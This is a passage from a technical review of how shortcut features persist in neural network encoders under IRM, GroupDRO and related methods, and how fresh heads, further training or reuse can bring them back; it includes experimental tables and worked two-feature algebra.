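With the original heads, GroupDRO was almost 22 points ahead on Waterbirds and almost 47 on CelebA. With new heads, it was slightly behind on Waterbirds and less than two points ahead on CelebA. New heads did not improve the best GroupDRO models, except on the satellite images, where the data for the new head came from later years than the training data. GroupDRO's own head was therefore already close to the best one for its features.

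These GroupDRO results depend on stopping training at the right time. Without early stopping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5%, but training a new head raised it to 88.2%. Longer training had apparently shifted the head's weights towards the shortcut while leaving most of the core information in the encoder.

However, this comparison measures core features, so it doesn't show that GroupDRO left the shortcut in place. With a head fitted on balanced data, an encoder that outputs shape and colour does as well as one that outputs shape alone. Showing that the shortcut remains requires direct probes, such as those that predict the background from GroupDRO features.

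Izmailov and colleagues measured how easily a head could learn to predict the shortcut, but their tables give the results only for ERM. The effect of training varied between data sets. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is the presence of negative words, fine-tuning BERT raised worst-group accuracy in predicting the shortcut from 69.9% to 83.6%. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from many models, and on Waterbirds there was no consistent trend for the background.

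Stronger regularisation did not reliably remove the shortcut either. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero. On MultiNLI, increasing it from 0 to 3 made the shortcut easier to predict, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 94.4%. It also made the core feature harder to recover, lowering worst-group accuracy after head retraining from 73.8% to 66.0%. Only much stronger weight decay made the shortcut hard to predict, and it also destroyed the core feature.

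Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether ERM features are good enough for a new domain, such as sketches when the training images are photographs and paintings. They trained an encoder with ERM on the training domains and froze it, then fitted a linear head on data from all domains, including separate examples from the test domain. This improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. Accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all domains, though the gap was about five points in a few cases. The same procedure did not work well on pre-trained features without the ERM stage, so the encoder's large number of features does not by itself explain the result.

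This experiment is similarly limited because a head fitted on the test domain can use any feature that predicts the label there, including a shortcut specific to that domain. The head's success shows that the encoder contains enough information to predict the label, but not which information the head used.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared methods that trained only the head, without data from the test domain. IRM had higher average accuracy than ERM in 13 of the 18 test domains, even though both used the same features. They infer that when IRM and GroupDRO help in full networks, the main reason is probably a better linear classifier. But when ERM weighted each training domain equally, its accuracy was less than one point from IRM's in every domain. Much of IRM's advantage here may therefore have come from balancing the domains rather than from the invariance penalty.

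### Why IRMv1 depends on existing features

IRMv1 struggles to learn features from scratch because a network that outputs zero for every input already has a penalty of zero. In the two-feature model with squared loss, the outputs 0 and 0.5*g* both have zero penalty, but the output halfway between them, 0.25*g*, has a penalty of (0.0625 − 0.125)² ≈ 0.0039 in each environment. With a penalty weight of 10,000, this adds about 39 to the objective, while moving from 0 to 0.5*g* lowers the loss by only 0.125. A network that starts near zero and takes small steps downhill will therefore stay near zero.

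Chen and colleagues prove that if the penalty weight is large enough from the start of training, the IRMv1 penalty approaches zero while their convolutional network learns almost nothing about either feature. This holds for any number of training environments.

The result is different when IRMv1 starts from a network that ERM has already trained. In the two-feature model, ERM's output is 0.29*g* + 0.60*c*, and the penalty's gradient there lowers the weight on colour and raises the weight on shape by a slightly smaller amount. Chen and colleagues prove that the first IRMv1 step after ERM has converged in their network also weakens the shortcut and strengthens the core feature. But they also prove that if ERM has learned the shortcut and hardly any of the core feature, the next IRMv1 step weakens the core feature further.

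In this theory, IRMv1 lowers the shortcut's coefficient in the hidden layer, but this does not show that it would remove the shortcut from the encoder of a network with a trainable head. Chen and colleagues fix the output layer in their model, so changing the hidden layer is the only way to reduce the shortcut's influence. A trainable head could reduce its own weight on the shortcut instead. The theorem also covers only one step, so it does not prove that the coefficient reaches zero.

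Their experiments on Colored MNIST show how much the classifier can achieve by itself. They trained encoders with ERM or their own method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), and then applied different objectives. The table shows accuracy when the colours are reversed.

| Encoder | ERM objective | IRMv1 | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM features, encoder keeps training | 17.1% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| ERM features, frozen | 12.4% | 59.8% | 66.0% |
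| FeAT features, frozen | 17.3% | 70.6% | 70.8% |

With a frozen ERM encoder, changing only the classifier's objective from ERM to IRMv1 raised accuracy by 47 points. When the encoder could also change, the difference was 50 points. In both frozen rows, the ERM classifier mostly followed colour, so the features still contained colour information. The IRMv1 classifier followed colour much less on the same features.

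FeAT is designed to learn a wider range of features before invariant training begins. In each round, it splits the training data into examples the current model gets right and examples it gets wrong. It then trains on the misclassified examples to find new features and on the rest to retain the old ones. With FeAT, IRMv1 improved from 59.8% to 70.6%, which suggests that missing or weak core features had limited it. A network trained without the shortcut reached 72.0%.

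IRMv1 may also use only some of the available core features. *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in graphs, which represent objects such as molecules as nodes and edges. The researchers attached three core patterns to each graph and later deleted two of them. A model that had learned all three should have lost little confidence, since one remained.

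The researchers measured how far the changes in confidence were from zero. On two versions of the data, the distances were 0.36 and 0.32 for IRMv1, and 0.15 and 0.16 for their own method, which learns shortcut features first and then removes them from ERM features. In some graphs, IRMv1 apparently depended on only some of the core patterns. The comparison did not include ERM, so it does not show whether IRMv1 lost patterns that ERM had learned.

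*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) proves that, in one model of graph data, the IRMv1 and VREx objectives both have solutions that still use the shortcut, although both methods can learn the core feature in the corresponding model without a graph. This theorem is more relevant to whether IRMv1 keeps shortcut features than the experiment by Yao and colleagues, which does not test this directly.

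There may also be a tradeoff between keeping core features and removing shortcuts. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) proposes deleting shortcut edges instead of selecting core ones. This preserves more of the core pattern, but some shortcut edges remain hard to remove.

### Whether shortcut features fade once the core feature is learned

A network might gradually lose a shortcut after it learns a better rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters* that this depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. In one of their tasks, each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label is the product of ten of these numbers, and the shortcut is the product of four others, which is much easier to learn.

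In one set of experiments, small networks were trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and new classifier heads were repeatedly fitted to check which features were readable. When the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, it remained easy to read long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularisation. When it agreed only about 60% of the time, it became harder to read as the network learned the core feature.

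A simplified version of their theory helps explain the difference. Suppose the score is *a* times the core feature plus *b* times the shortcut. The core feature is always right and the shortcut is right with probability *q*. With σ as the logistic function, the average loss is

−*q* log σ(*a* + *b*) − (1 − *q*) log σ(*a* − *b*).

This loss never reaches zero, so extra confidence on the examples where the shortcut is right still reduces it. If the network has not learned the core feature, so that *a* = 0, the best value of *b* is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). As *a* grows, the best *b* falls towards half that value, from 2.2 to 1.1 for *q* = 0.9 and from 0.41 to 0.20 for *q* = 0.6. The paper states that *b* would vanish as *a* grows without limit, but minimising the loss over *b* for each value of *a* gives the halved value instead. ERM therefore still favours using a strong shortcut, even when the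 core feature is perfect.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the hidden units divided into two largely separate groups, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by reducing the head's weights on the shortcut group relative to those on the core group. They assume this separation in their theory and note that it may not hold in real data.

Robust objectives can make the best value of *b* zero, for instance by balancing the groups, but *b* is the product of *k*, the strength with which the encoder passes on colour, and *u*, the head's weight on it. The output depends only on this product. If *G* is the derivative of the objective with respect to *ku*, gradient descent changes *k* in proportion to −*uG* and *u* in proportion to −*kG*. Once *u* reaches zero, the objective therefore no longer changes *k*.

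With very small steps, the same learning rate for *k* and *u*, and no weight decay, *k*² − *u*² stays constant. Suppose a pre-trained encoder starts with *k* = 1 and a new head with *u* = 0. ERM might raise them to 1.25 and 0.75. If robust training then brings *ku* back to zero, *k* returns to 1 and *u* to 0, so the encoder represents colour as strongly as it did at the start.

If *u* starts out larger than *k*, *k* reaches zero first and the shortcut is removed. Weight decay can also keep shrinking *k* after *u* has reached zero, although a new linear head can undo any shrinkage that stops short of zero. Real encoders share weights between features, so this calculation explains why a shortcut can survive but doesn't prove that it will.

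### Evidence that the encoder matters too

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the head accounts for only part of shortcut learning, although the results on head retraining might suggest that it is the main cause. They trained some layers of each network on clean data, in which the shortcut had no link to the label, and the other layers on biased data.

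On Waterbirds, one network had an error rate of 2.1% when all its layers were trained on clean data and 18.2% when all were trained on biased data, in which the background almost always matched the bird. Training only the head on clean data eliminated about two-thirds of this increase. Training only the encoder (every layer except the head) on clean data eliminated more than 99% of it. That encoder may still have represented the background, but the head hardly relied on it, even though the head was trained on biased data.

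The effect was slightly weaker on CelebA, where a biased head on a clean encoder still caused up to 17.5% of the full increase in error, depending on the network type. The study shows that an encoder can strongly affect how much harm a biased head does, but not how IRM or GroupDRO would change each layer, because all its networks used ordinary training.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, give the clearest evidence here that a network can replace a shortcut during training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, which matched the correct answer in 90% of training examples.

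Transformers with two layers and two attention heads learned the shortcut first, but in 23 of 30 runs they later reached 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. None of the 30 runs with one layer and one attention head did so. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the network uses the shortcut to answer 90% of the training examples correctly and with high confidence, those examples have little further effect on training. The other 10% then dominate the gradient and push the network towards the correct rule, if it has enough capacity to learn it.

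The network's internal computation also changed. Early in training, the two-layer models' attention to a number closely followed its size, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but by the end the correlation had fallen to 0.68. Runs that learned the correct rule gave the largest number 22% of the attention on average, compared with 62% in the other runs.

This is evidence against any general claim that shortcut computations survive training. It does not directly contradict the results of Qiu and colleagues, who tested whether a new head could read the shortcut, because Chou and Hoang examined how attention selected the numbers. A network could stop selecting the largest number and still represent whether that number is odd or even, particularly since it is part of the sum.

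Chou and Hoang call their evidence about the mechanism correlational, and they did not test IRM or GroupDRO. The advantage of deeper networks also reversed on one of their other tasks. The replacement was not always permanent either. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs reached 100% accuracy on the misleading examples at some point, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut's performance.

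## When a hidden shortcut comes back

A shortcut that the head ignores does no harm until something changes. The data may shift while the model stays the same, someone may fit a new head, training may continue, or another project may reuse the encoder. Teaching the head to ignore the shortcut can protect well against a shift in the data. It doesn't seem to protect much against the other three changes, although most of the evidence for this comes from GroupDRO and similar methods, not from IRM.

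### The data shift but the model does not

In their text experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder, a small language model called DistilBERT, and trained only the head. IRMv1 could therefore beat ERM only by making the head rely less on the shortcut.

The three tasks were to judge whether a book review is helpful, to assign a news article to one of four topics, and to tell descriptions of thrillers from descriptions of romances. In each task, the researchers created a shortcut in three ways:

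- **Label:** The label determined a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which they inserted throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Hidden cause:** An unobserved variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **Selection:** They inserted nothing but kept mostly typical examples, such as helpful reviews with high star ratings. These made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

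The test data reversed each shortcut completely. The table shows accuracy there, first for ERM and then for IRMv1.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 was ahead in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points behind, because it did not use a cue that still worked there.

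ERM relied more on the shortcut when the labels were noisier. On book reviews containing words chosen according to the label, flipping 25% of the training labels lowered ERM's accuracy on reversed data from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRMv1's hardly changed (67.6% and 67.2%). However, IRMv1 can detect the shortcut only if the shortcut's strength differs between the two environments, and its accuracy on reversed data tended to rise with that difference.

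These gains are probably larger than a user could expect, because the researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy on reversed data. In the same search, ERM beat IRMv1 with a hidden cause at every penalty weight, on all three tasks and at all four noise levels. At the chosen weight, ERM's lead was 2.3 to 5.4 points. The search averaged over two shortcut strengths, so it isn't directly comparable with the main experiment, but it suggests that IRMv1's advantage with a hidden cause depends on the set-up.

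### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut using Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained a head to tell the two apart. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the more common gender for their profession, while in the test data nobody did.

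Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1. The gain was larger where the professions were hard to distinguish by other means. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar.

IRMv1 worked better for some pairs than for others. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the head may still have relied partly on gender. The researchers had also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a more attractive cue, which partly explains the size of the gains.

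Actors' names were a harder case because a pre-trained encoder may already associate them with particular kinds of film. The researchers replaced some actors' names in film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then measured how many points of accuracy a model lost when test reviews contained the misleading name instead of the original text.

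| Training | Overall test accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, penalty weight 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRMv1, penalty weight 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, penalty weight 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, penalty weight 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A mild penalty reduced the loss slightly without lowering overall accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced the loss further but lowered accuracy. With the strongest penalty, a weight of 100, adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review made the model more likely to classify it correctly, so the name still affected the prediction, but in the opposite direction.

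The signed average of the two losses hides this because it keeps falling as the penalty grows, reaching 4.9 points at a weight of 100. The average absolute change falls to about 6 points at a weight of 75 and then rises to about 10. Apparently no single penalty weight could make the head ignore both names at once.

### When a small weight is enough

A classifier head may pass every test on familiar data and still give the shortcut a small weight. Suppose it computes 0.5*g* + 0.02*c*, where *g* is a digit's shape and *c* is its colour. If both are always +1 or −1, changing a digit's colour changes the score by only 0.04 and never changes the decision.

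The features of a real encoder can take larger values, for instance when a watermark is bigger or a colour more intense than in the training images. If the colour feature is *m* times as strong as before, it contributes 0.02*m* to the score. It overturns the decision when this contribution exceeds 0.5, which happens when *m* is greater than 25.

A single feature may never become that strong, but many weak shortcuts could have the same effect. If 26 shortcuts each have a weight of 0.02 and all point to the wrong class, they contribute 0.52 and outweigh the shape. Independent shortcuts would mostly cancel out, with a typical total of about 0.1. But shortcuts with a common source, such as one hospital's equipment and procedures, could all change together when the model is used at another hospital.

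A network that gives the shortcut zero weight on familiar data may still use it on unfamiliar data. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed an encoder that passes on the shortcut only for unfamiliar inputs, and their theorem gives a distance from the training data at which this happens. Suppose there are two training environments and 100 shortcut dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the shortcut's averages in a new environment lie about 3.4 standard deviations per dimension from all the training averages, the network makes the same predictions as an ERM model on at least 97% of inputs.

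A probe fitted and scored on the training data would detect almost no trace of the shortcut in this encoder, because the encoder represents the shortcut only for unfamiliar inputs, where the model uses it. A claim that the shortcut has been removed therefore needs to specify the range of inputs as well as the layer.

### A fresh head learns the shortcut again

People replace classifier heads for reasons such as a new set of classes or more recent data. If the encoder still contains the shortcut, whether the new head uses it depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label in its training data.

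Suppose an encoder outputs (*g*, *c*) and has the head (0.5, 0) that IRMv1 finds on Colored MNIST. Its accuracy is 75%, however colour relates to the label. Freezing the encoder and fitting a new head by least squares on the pooled training data gives the ERM weights again, about (0.29, 0.60). The sign of the new head's score always matches the colour, so accuracy on the reversed test falls from 75% to 10%. On data like the training data, accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, so a routine check would show an improvement.

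More generally, write *a* for E[*gy*] and *b* for E[*cy*] in the new data. When both are positive and shape and colour are independent given the label, the best weights on shape and colour are

*w*₁ = *a*(1 − *b*²)/(1 − *a*²*b*²) and *w*₂ = *b*(1 − *a*²)/(1 − *a*²*b*²).

The difference *w*₂ − *w*₁ has the same sign as (*b* − *a*)(1 + *ab*). A fresh head therefore follows colour exactly when colour agrees with the label more often than shape does.

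| Colour agrees with the label in the new data | Fresh head | Accuracy on the new data | Accuracy on the reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.50, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | (0.44, 0.31) | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | (0.35, 0.49) | 80% | 10% |
| 85% | (0.29, 0.60) | 85% | 10% |

Accuracy on reversed data changes abruptly. When colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, the head already gives colour considerable weight, but this does not yet affect that accuracy. Repainting a digit would reveal the weight, because it changes the score by 0.62. If the encoder outputs only shape, the fresh head gives shape a weight of 0.5 in every row, and accuracy stays at 75%.

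### The CelebA audit

Deng and colleagues ran this test on real photographs while studying a penalty on the encoder's features. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. They then froze each encoder and trained new heads on either the original biased training data or data balanced across the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks trained without the added penalty, averaged over three training runs.

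| Training method | Original head | Fresh head, biased data | Fresh head, balanced data | Gender read from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 81.3% | 93.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.6% | 42.2% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |

GroupDRO's lead over ERM was 42 points with the original heads but less than one point with fresh heads fitted on biased data, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Last-layer retraining would be expected to lose its advantage in this test because it leaves the ERM encoder unchanged. GroupDRO trains the whole network and could have changed the encoder, but any changes it made did not prevent a new head from relying on the shortcut.

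The successful gender probe makes it plausible that the fresh head relied on gender. About 58% of the training images show women, so always answering "woman" would be far less accurate than 92.5%. But Deng and colleagues caution that gender may not explain the whole drop from 86.3% to 40.7%. Differences in optimisation, in the margins between classes and in the available information about hair colour could also contribute.

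Their comparison of balanced and biased heads has a similar limitation. They fitted the balanced heads on validation images and the biased heads on training images, using a different algorithm for each type. They also didn't balance the gender probe for hair colour, so some of its accuracy could come from the link between gender and hair colour.

The rarity of blond hair is another possible cause. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a head fitted on these images can reduce its training error by answering "not blond" when a portrait is ambiguous. This could lower accuracy for blond men even if the head did not use gender. Fitting the fresh heads with equal total weight on blond and non-blond images, but without balancing gender, would help separate the two effects.

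The study of occupations by Orgad and colleagues supports the broad pattern outside CelebA. In that study, training a new head on the original biographies undid more than half of the improvement from subsampling.

### Whether the result applies to IRM

The audit did not test IRM, and its result may not hold there. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tracked a measure of how much shortcut-related variation between environments a network's features contained during IRM training on Colored MNIST. The measure fell while accuracy under the shift improved, which the paper interprets as a possible sign that training was suppressing colour in the representation.

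However, Oh and colleagues could still read the colour of every digit from IRM's features after training, so suppressing colour had not removed it. Both findings could be correct if IRM makes colour a smaller part of the representation but leaves it readable. A newly trained classifier head could then recover colour, though perhaps only with larger weights.

No study discussed here has trained a new head on biased data using an IRMv1 encoder and compared the result with that of an ERM encoder. The experiment would be simple to run on Colored MNIST. Until someone runs it, the case against relying on IRM after a change of head rests on the colour probe, the algebra of the two-feature example and the results for related methods.

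### Whitening the features first

Rescaling the features before fitting can make fresh heads less reliant on shortcuts. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that most heads are trained with a penalty on large weights. This penalty favours features that vary a lot. If an encoder outputs (*g*, 5*c*), a weight of 0.1 on the second feature affects the score as much as a weight of 0.5 on the first, but its square is 0.01 instead of 0.25.

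Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features and transforms them so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. It doesn't require labels for the shortcut or knowledge of what it is.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a fresh head by 13.5 points. It also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The researchers suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI, negative words, may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed to classify some sentence pairs correctly. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining on balanced data improved accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two data sets.

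Their theory covers a favourable case in which the core feature almost determines the label and the shortcut varies five times as much. In their simulation, the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. For a very large data set with even more noise features than examples, their formula gives whitened weights of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.02 on the shortcut, on a common scale.

Whitening doesn't remove the shortcut from the features, because another linear transformation can reverse it. It also wouldn't help in the two-feature example, because an unpenalised least-squares head makes the same predictions before and after whitening and would still rely on colour.

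Whitening could even do harm if earlier training has scaled down the shortcut feature. Suppose the encoder outputs (*g*, 0.1*c*), and we fit a head on the pooled Colored MNIST data by minimising half the squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. Recovering colour requires a large weight, which the penalty discourages.

| Features | Score of the fresh head | Accuracy on the reversed test |
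|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44*g* + 0.05*c* | 75% |
| Whitened | 0.26*g* + 0.54*c* | 10% |

Whitening restores colour to full strength, and the classifier head relies on it again. Holstege and colleagues tested ordinarily trained encoders, in which the shortcut is likely to be prominent. Their results don't show what whitening would do after IRM or GroupDRO, so anyone using it after those methods should compare heads trained with and without whitening on data where the shortcut is misleading.

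### Ordinary training continues

An update may also retrain the whole network. Deng and colleagues trained their already trained CelebA networks for another 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, using ERM on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% for GroupDRO, from 81.1% to 42.8% for Just Train Twice, and from 80.6% to 43.7% for last-layer retraining. The ERM network fell from 43.9% to 40.9%.

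Robust training therefore left almost no lasting advantage. But this test cannot show whether the shortcut was in the encoder all along, because further training can also restore a feature that was removed.

The two-feature model suggests how much difference removal would make. Let *k* again be the strength with which the encoder passes on colour and *u* the head's weight on it. With the weight on shape held at 0.5, small gradient steps on the pooled Colored MNIST data increase *ku* at the rate

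(*k*² + *u*²)(0.525 − *ku*).

If the head merely ignores colour, with *k* = 1 and *u* = 0, *ku* starts to grow immediately. If training has almost removed colour, with *k* and *u* both at 0.01, *ku* takes about 30 times as long to reach 0.1. Removal can greatly delay a shortcut's return but doesn't prevent it if the shortcut still helps on the new data. Measuring worst-group accuracy after each epoch would show more about the encoder than measuring it only after 30 epochs.

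Further training on data without the shortcut may not fix the problem either. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain why in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, using a linear classifier and a small new data set. Each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input, so the weights cannot change in a direction that is absent from all the new inputs. If a classifier has learned to rely on a watermark and the new images contain none, it may keep its old weight on the watermark, and a later image with one could trigger the old behaviour.

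### The encoder moves to another task

Reusing an encoder for a different task raises a further problem, because a shortcut in the old task may be a useful feature in the new one. Deng and colleagues froze the encoders they had trained to recognise blond hair, then fitted new heads on the standard biased data to predict whether a person is smiling. Each group was again a combination of label and gender.

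| Encoder trained with | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.1% | 74.2% | 10.4 points |
| Just Train Twice | 80.1% | 71.3% | 13.1 points |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.1% | 72.7% | 10.8 points |
| GroupDRO | 80.4% | 74.0% | 9.5 points |

GroupDRO's robustness in recognising blond hair did not carry over to recognising smiles. Its encoder was no better than ERM's for the worst group, although the gap between groups was slightly smaller.

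The smile experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden shortcut than the results from new heads trained to recognise blond hair. The researchers point out that visual features linked to gender may be partly useful for recognising smiles, so using them is not always a mistake. They treat the experiment as a secondary test, and it gave mixed results for encoders trained with the added penalty.

Salman and colleagues give clearer examples of a shortcut carrying over to a new task, but their encoders were trained in the ordinary way. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify faces as old or young on CelebA images in which most old people were men and most young people were women. They then froze the encoder and fitted a new head on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The new model was still more likely to call a man old and a woman young.

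This seems to conflict with the success of last-layer retraining on balanced data. Whether retraining works may depend on how the encoder represents the two cues. If it outputs *g* and *c* separately, a new head can set the weight on *c* to zero. If it outputs only the sum *g* + 2*c*, every head that uses this number depends on colour, even when trained on balanced data. Real encoders probably fall between these extremes, so balanced data can reduce the effect of a shortcut without eliminating it.

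Retraining the encoder can solve this problem. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained a network on the altered dataset. After they fitted a new head for a different task, adding the square to a test image could still cause errors. Adding squares at random to the new training images prevented these errors when they retrained the whole network, but only partly when they kept the encoder frozen.

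*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) similarly found that models can inherit biases from pre-training, but that fairly small changes to the finetuning data can correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. Retraining the whole network can therefore restore a shortcut or counteract it, depending on whether the shortcut predicts the label in the new data, is absent from the data, or is present but no longer linked to the label.

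## Removing the shortcut from the features

A new head cannot recover a shortcut that the encoder no longer passes on, so the most direct protection is to change the features. Methods for doing this train the encoder against an adversary, limit the information it passes on, align the features of examples with the same label, or edit the features after training. They can make a shortcut much harder to detect, but none guarantees that every probe will fail. Most also need labels for the shortcut, which IRM does not.

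### Training against an adversary

In domain-adversarial training, the encoder receives the gradient of the second classifier, the adversary, with its sign reversed, so it learns features that make the adversary's task harder. To remove colour in Colored MNIST, the adversary has to predict colour instead of the environment. The encoder then minimises

label loss − λ · adversary's loss,

where λ sets the strength of the adversarial term.

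Features that left the adversary no better than guessing would be independent of the shortcut if the adversary could learn any function and were always fully trained, but real adversaries fall short of this. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers with an adversary to hide author attributes such as race, gender and age. The adversaries' accuracy ended close to chance, but new classifiers trained on the finished features still recovered the attributes substantially more often than chance. An encoder only has to defeat the adversary it trains with, which may be easier than deleting the information. The adversary's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of removal, and checking for it requires training a new probe on the frozen encoder.

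On biased data, even a perfect adversary would make the encoder lose useful information about shape. Shape and colour are correlated in the training images of Colored MNIST, so an adversary can predict colour better than chance from an encoder that outputs only shape. To prevent this, the encoder has to corrupt the shape information, for instance by outputting the wrong shape in about a quarter of the images where shape and colour match. Shape alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy, but no prediction that is independent of colour can exceed 59.4% on these images. Training the adversary on balanced data, or only comparing images with the same label, avoids this loss.

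### Limiting the information

An information bottleneck doesn't need shortcut labels. Ahuja and colleagues' version, IB-IRM, picks the predictor with the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries, from those that satisfy strict IRM and have a low enough average loss.

In the two-bit case, strict IRM accepts a representation that keeps both the core feature and the shortcut, a noisy copy of it. If the two match 90% of the time, keeping both takes 1.47 bits per example, while the core feature alone takes 1 bit. The shortcut alone also takes 1 bit, but predicting from it causes errors, so the bottleneck selects the core feature.

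Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM succeeds in a linear model where ERM and IRM fail. The proof mainly assumes that the core features contain all the information in the input about the label, that their values in new environments stay within the range seen in training, and that the shortcut is a linear function of the core features plus bounded noise.

However, the bottleneck in this theorem applies to the network's output. The practical objective adds the variance of the output to IRMv1, and the output 0.5*g* has a variance of 0.25 whether the encoder passes on (*g*, *c*) or *g* alone. A network can therefore also satisfy this objective while its encoder keeps colour. A variance penalty on the last hidden layer would differ between the two encoders, but shrinking colour would lower the penalty almost as much as removing colour.

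The experiments gave mixed results even for accuracy. On one synthetic task with fully informative core features and three training environments, IB-IRM cut the test error from IRM's 45% to zero. With six environments, IB-IRM's error was 43%, while the bottleneck without the IRM penalty had an error of 2%.

The bottleneck can also select the shortcut, because the shortcut may be the simpler feature. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example in which the core feature takes six values, from −4 to 4, and its sign determines the label. The shortcut takes only two values in each environment and also predicts every training label correctly. The core feature has an entropy of 2.6 bits and the shortcut 1 bit, so IB-IRM can select the shortcut and then get every prediction wrong when the shortcut is reversed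 at test time.

Their own method asks a person for help:

1. Train a linear model with the bottleneck and find the input directions it uses.
2. Take one example and push it to extreme values along those directions, once each way.
3. Ask a person to label the two edited examples.
4. If the labels are the same, treat the directions as shortcuts, delete them and start again with what is left.

On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, this method reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM and 20.4% for IRM. The IRM result is far below the 66.9% reported in 2019, so the ranking may depend heavily on the settings. The method's guarantee covers linear models. People may also find it hard to label images edited this way.

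### Aligning features within each class

Deng and colleagues add a penalty that acts on the encoder alone. For each class *y*, it compares the average feature vector μ of the examples with each value of the shortcut *s*:

(1/*C*) Σ_y ‖μ(*y*, *s* = 1) − μ(*y*, *s* = 0)‖² / *d*,

where *C* is the number of classes and *d* the number of features. On CelebA, the penalty pulls the average for blond men towards the average for blond women, and does the same for men and women with other hair colours.

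The penalty needs to compare examples within a class. Shape and colour are correlated in the pooled Colored MNIST training data, so if an encoder outputs only shape, its average outputs for the two colours differ by 0.7. Among digits with the same label, the averages do not differ, so the penalty does not penalise shape. For an encoder that outputs (*g*, *kc*), the penalty is 2*k*². Unlike IRMv1's penalty, this is zero only if the encoder drops colour, regardless of the head.

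The table shows what happened when Deng and colleagues added the penalty to GroupDRO on CelebA. The first three rows and the last give worst-group accuracy for blond hair, and the other rows give linear-probe accuracy.

| Measurement | GroupDRO | GroupDRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original head | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Fresh head, biased data | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| Fresh head, balanced data | 81.3% | 84.4% |
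| Probe for gender | 92.5% | 72.2% |
| Probe for lipstick | 88.4% | 67.8% |
| Probe for heavy make-up | 85.5% | 70.2% |
| Probe for black hair | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| After 30 more epochs of ERM | 42.6% | 44.4% |

The penalty hardly changed the original head's accuracy, but it raised the fresh biased head's accuracy by 23.4 points. This is the clearest evidence discussed here that changing how the encoder is trained can protect a later head. The protection is partial, since the fresh head is still 24 points behind the original one.

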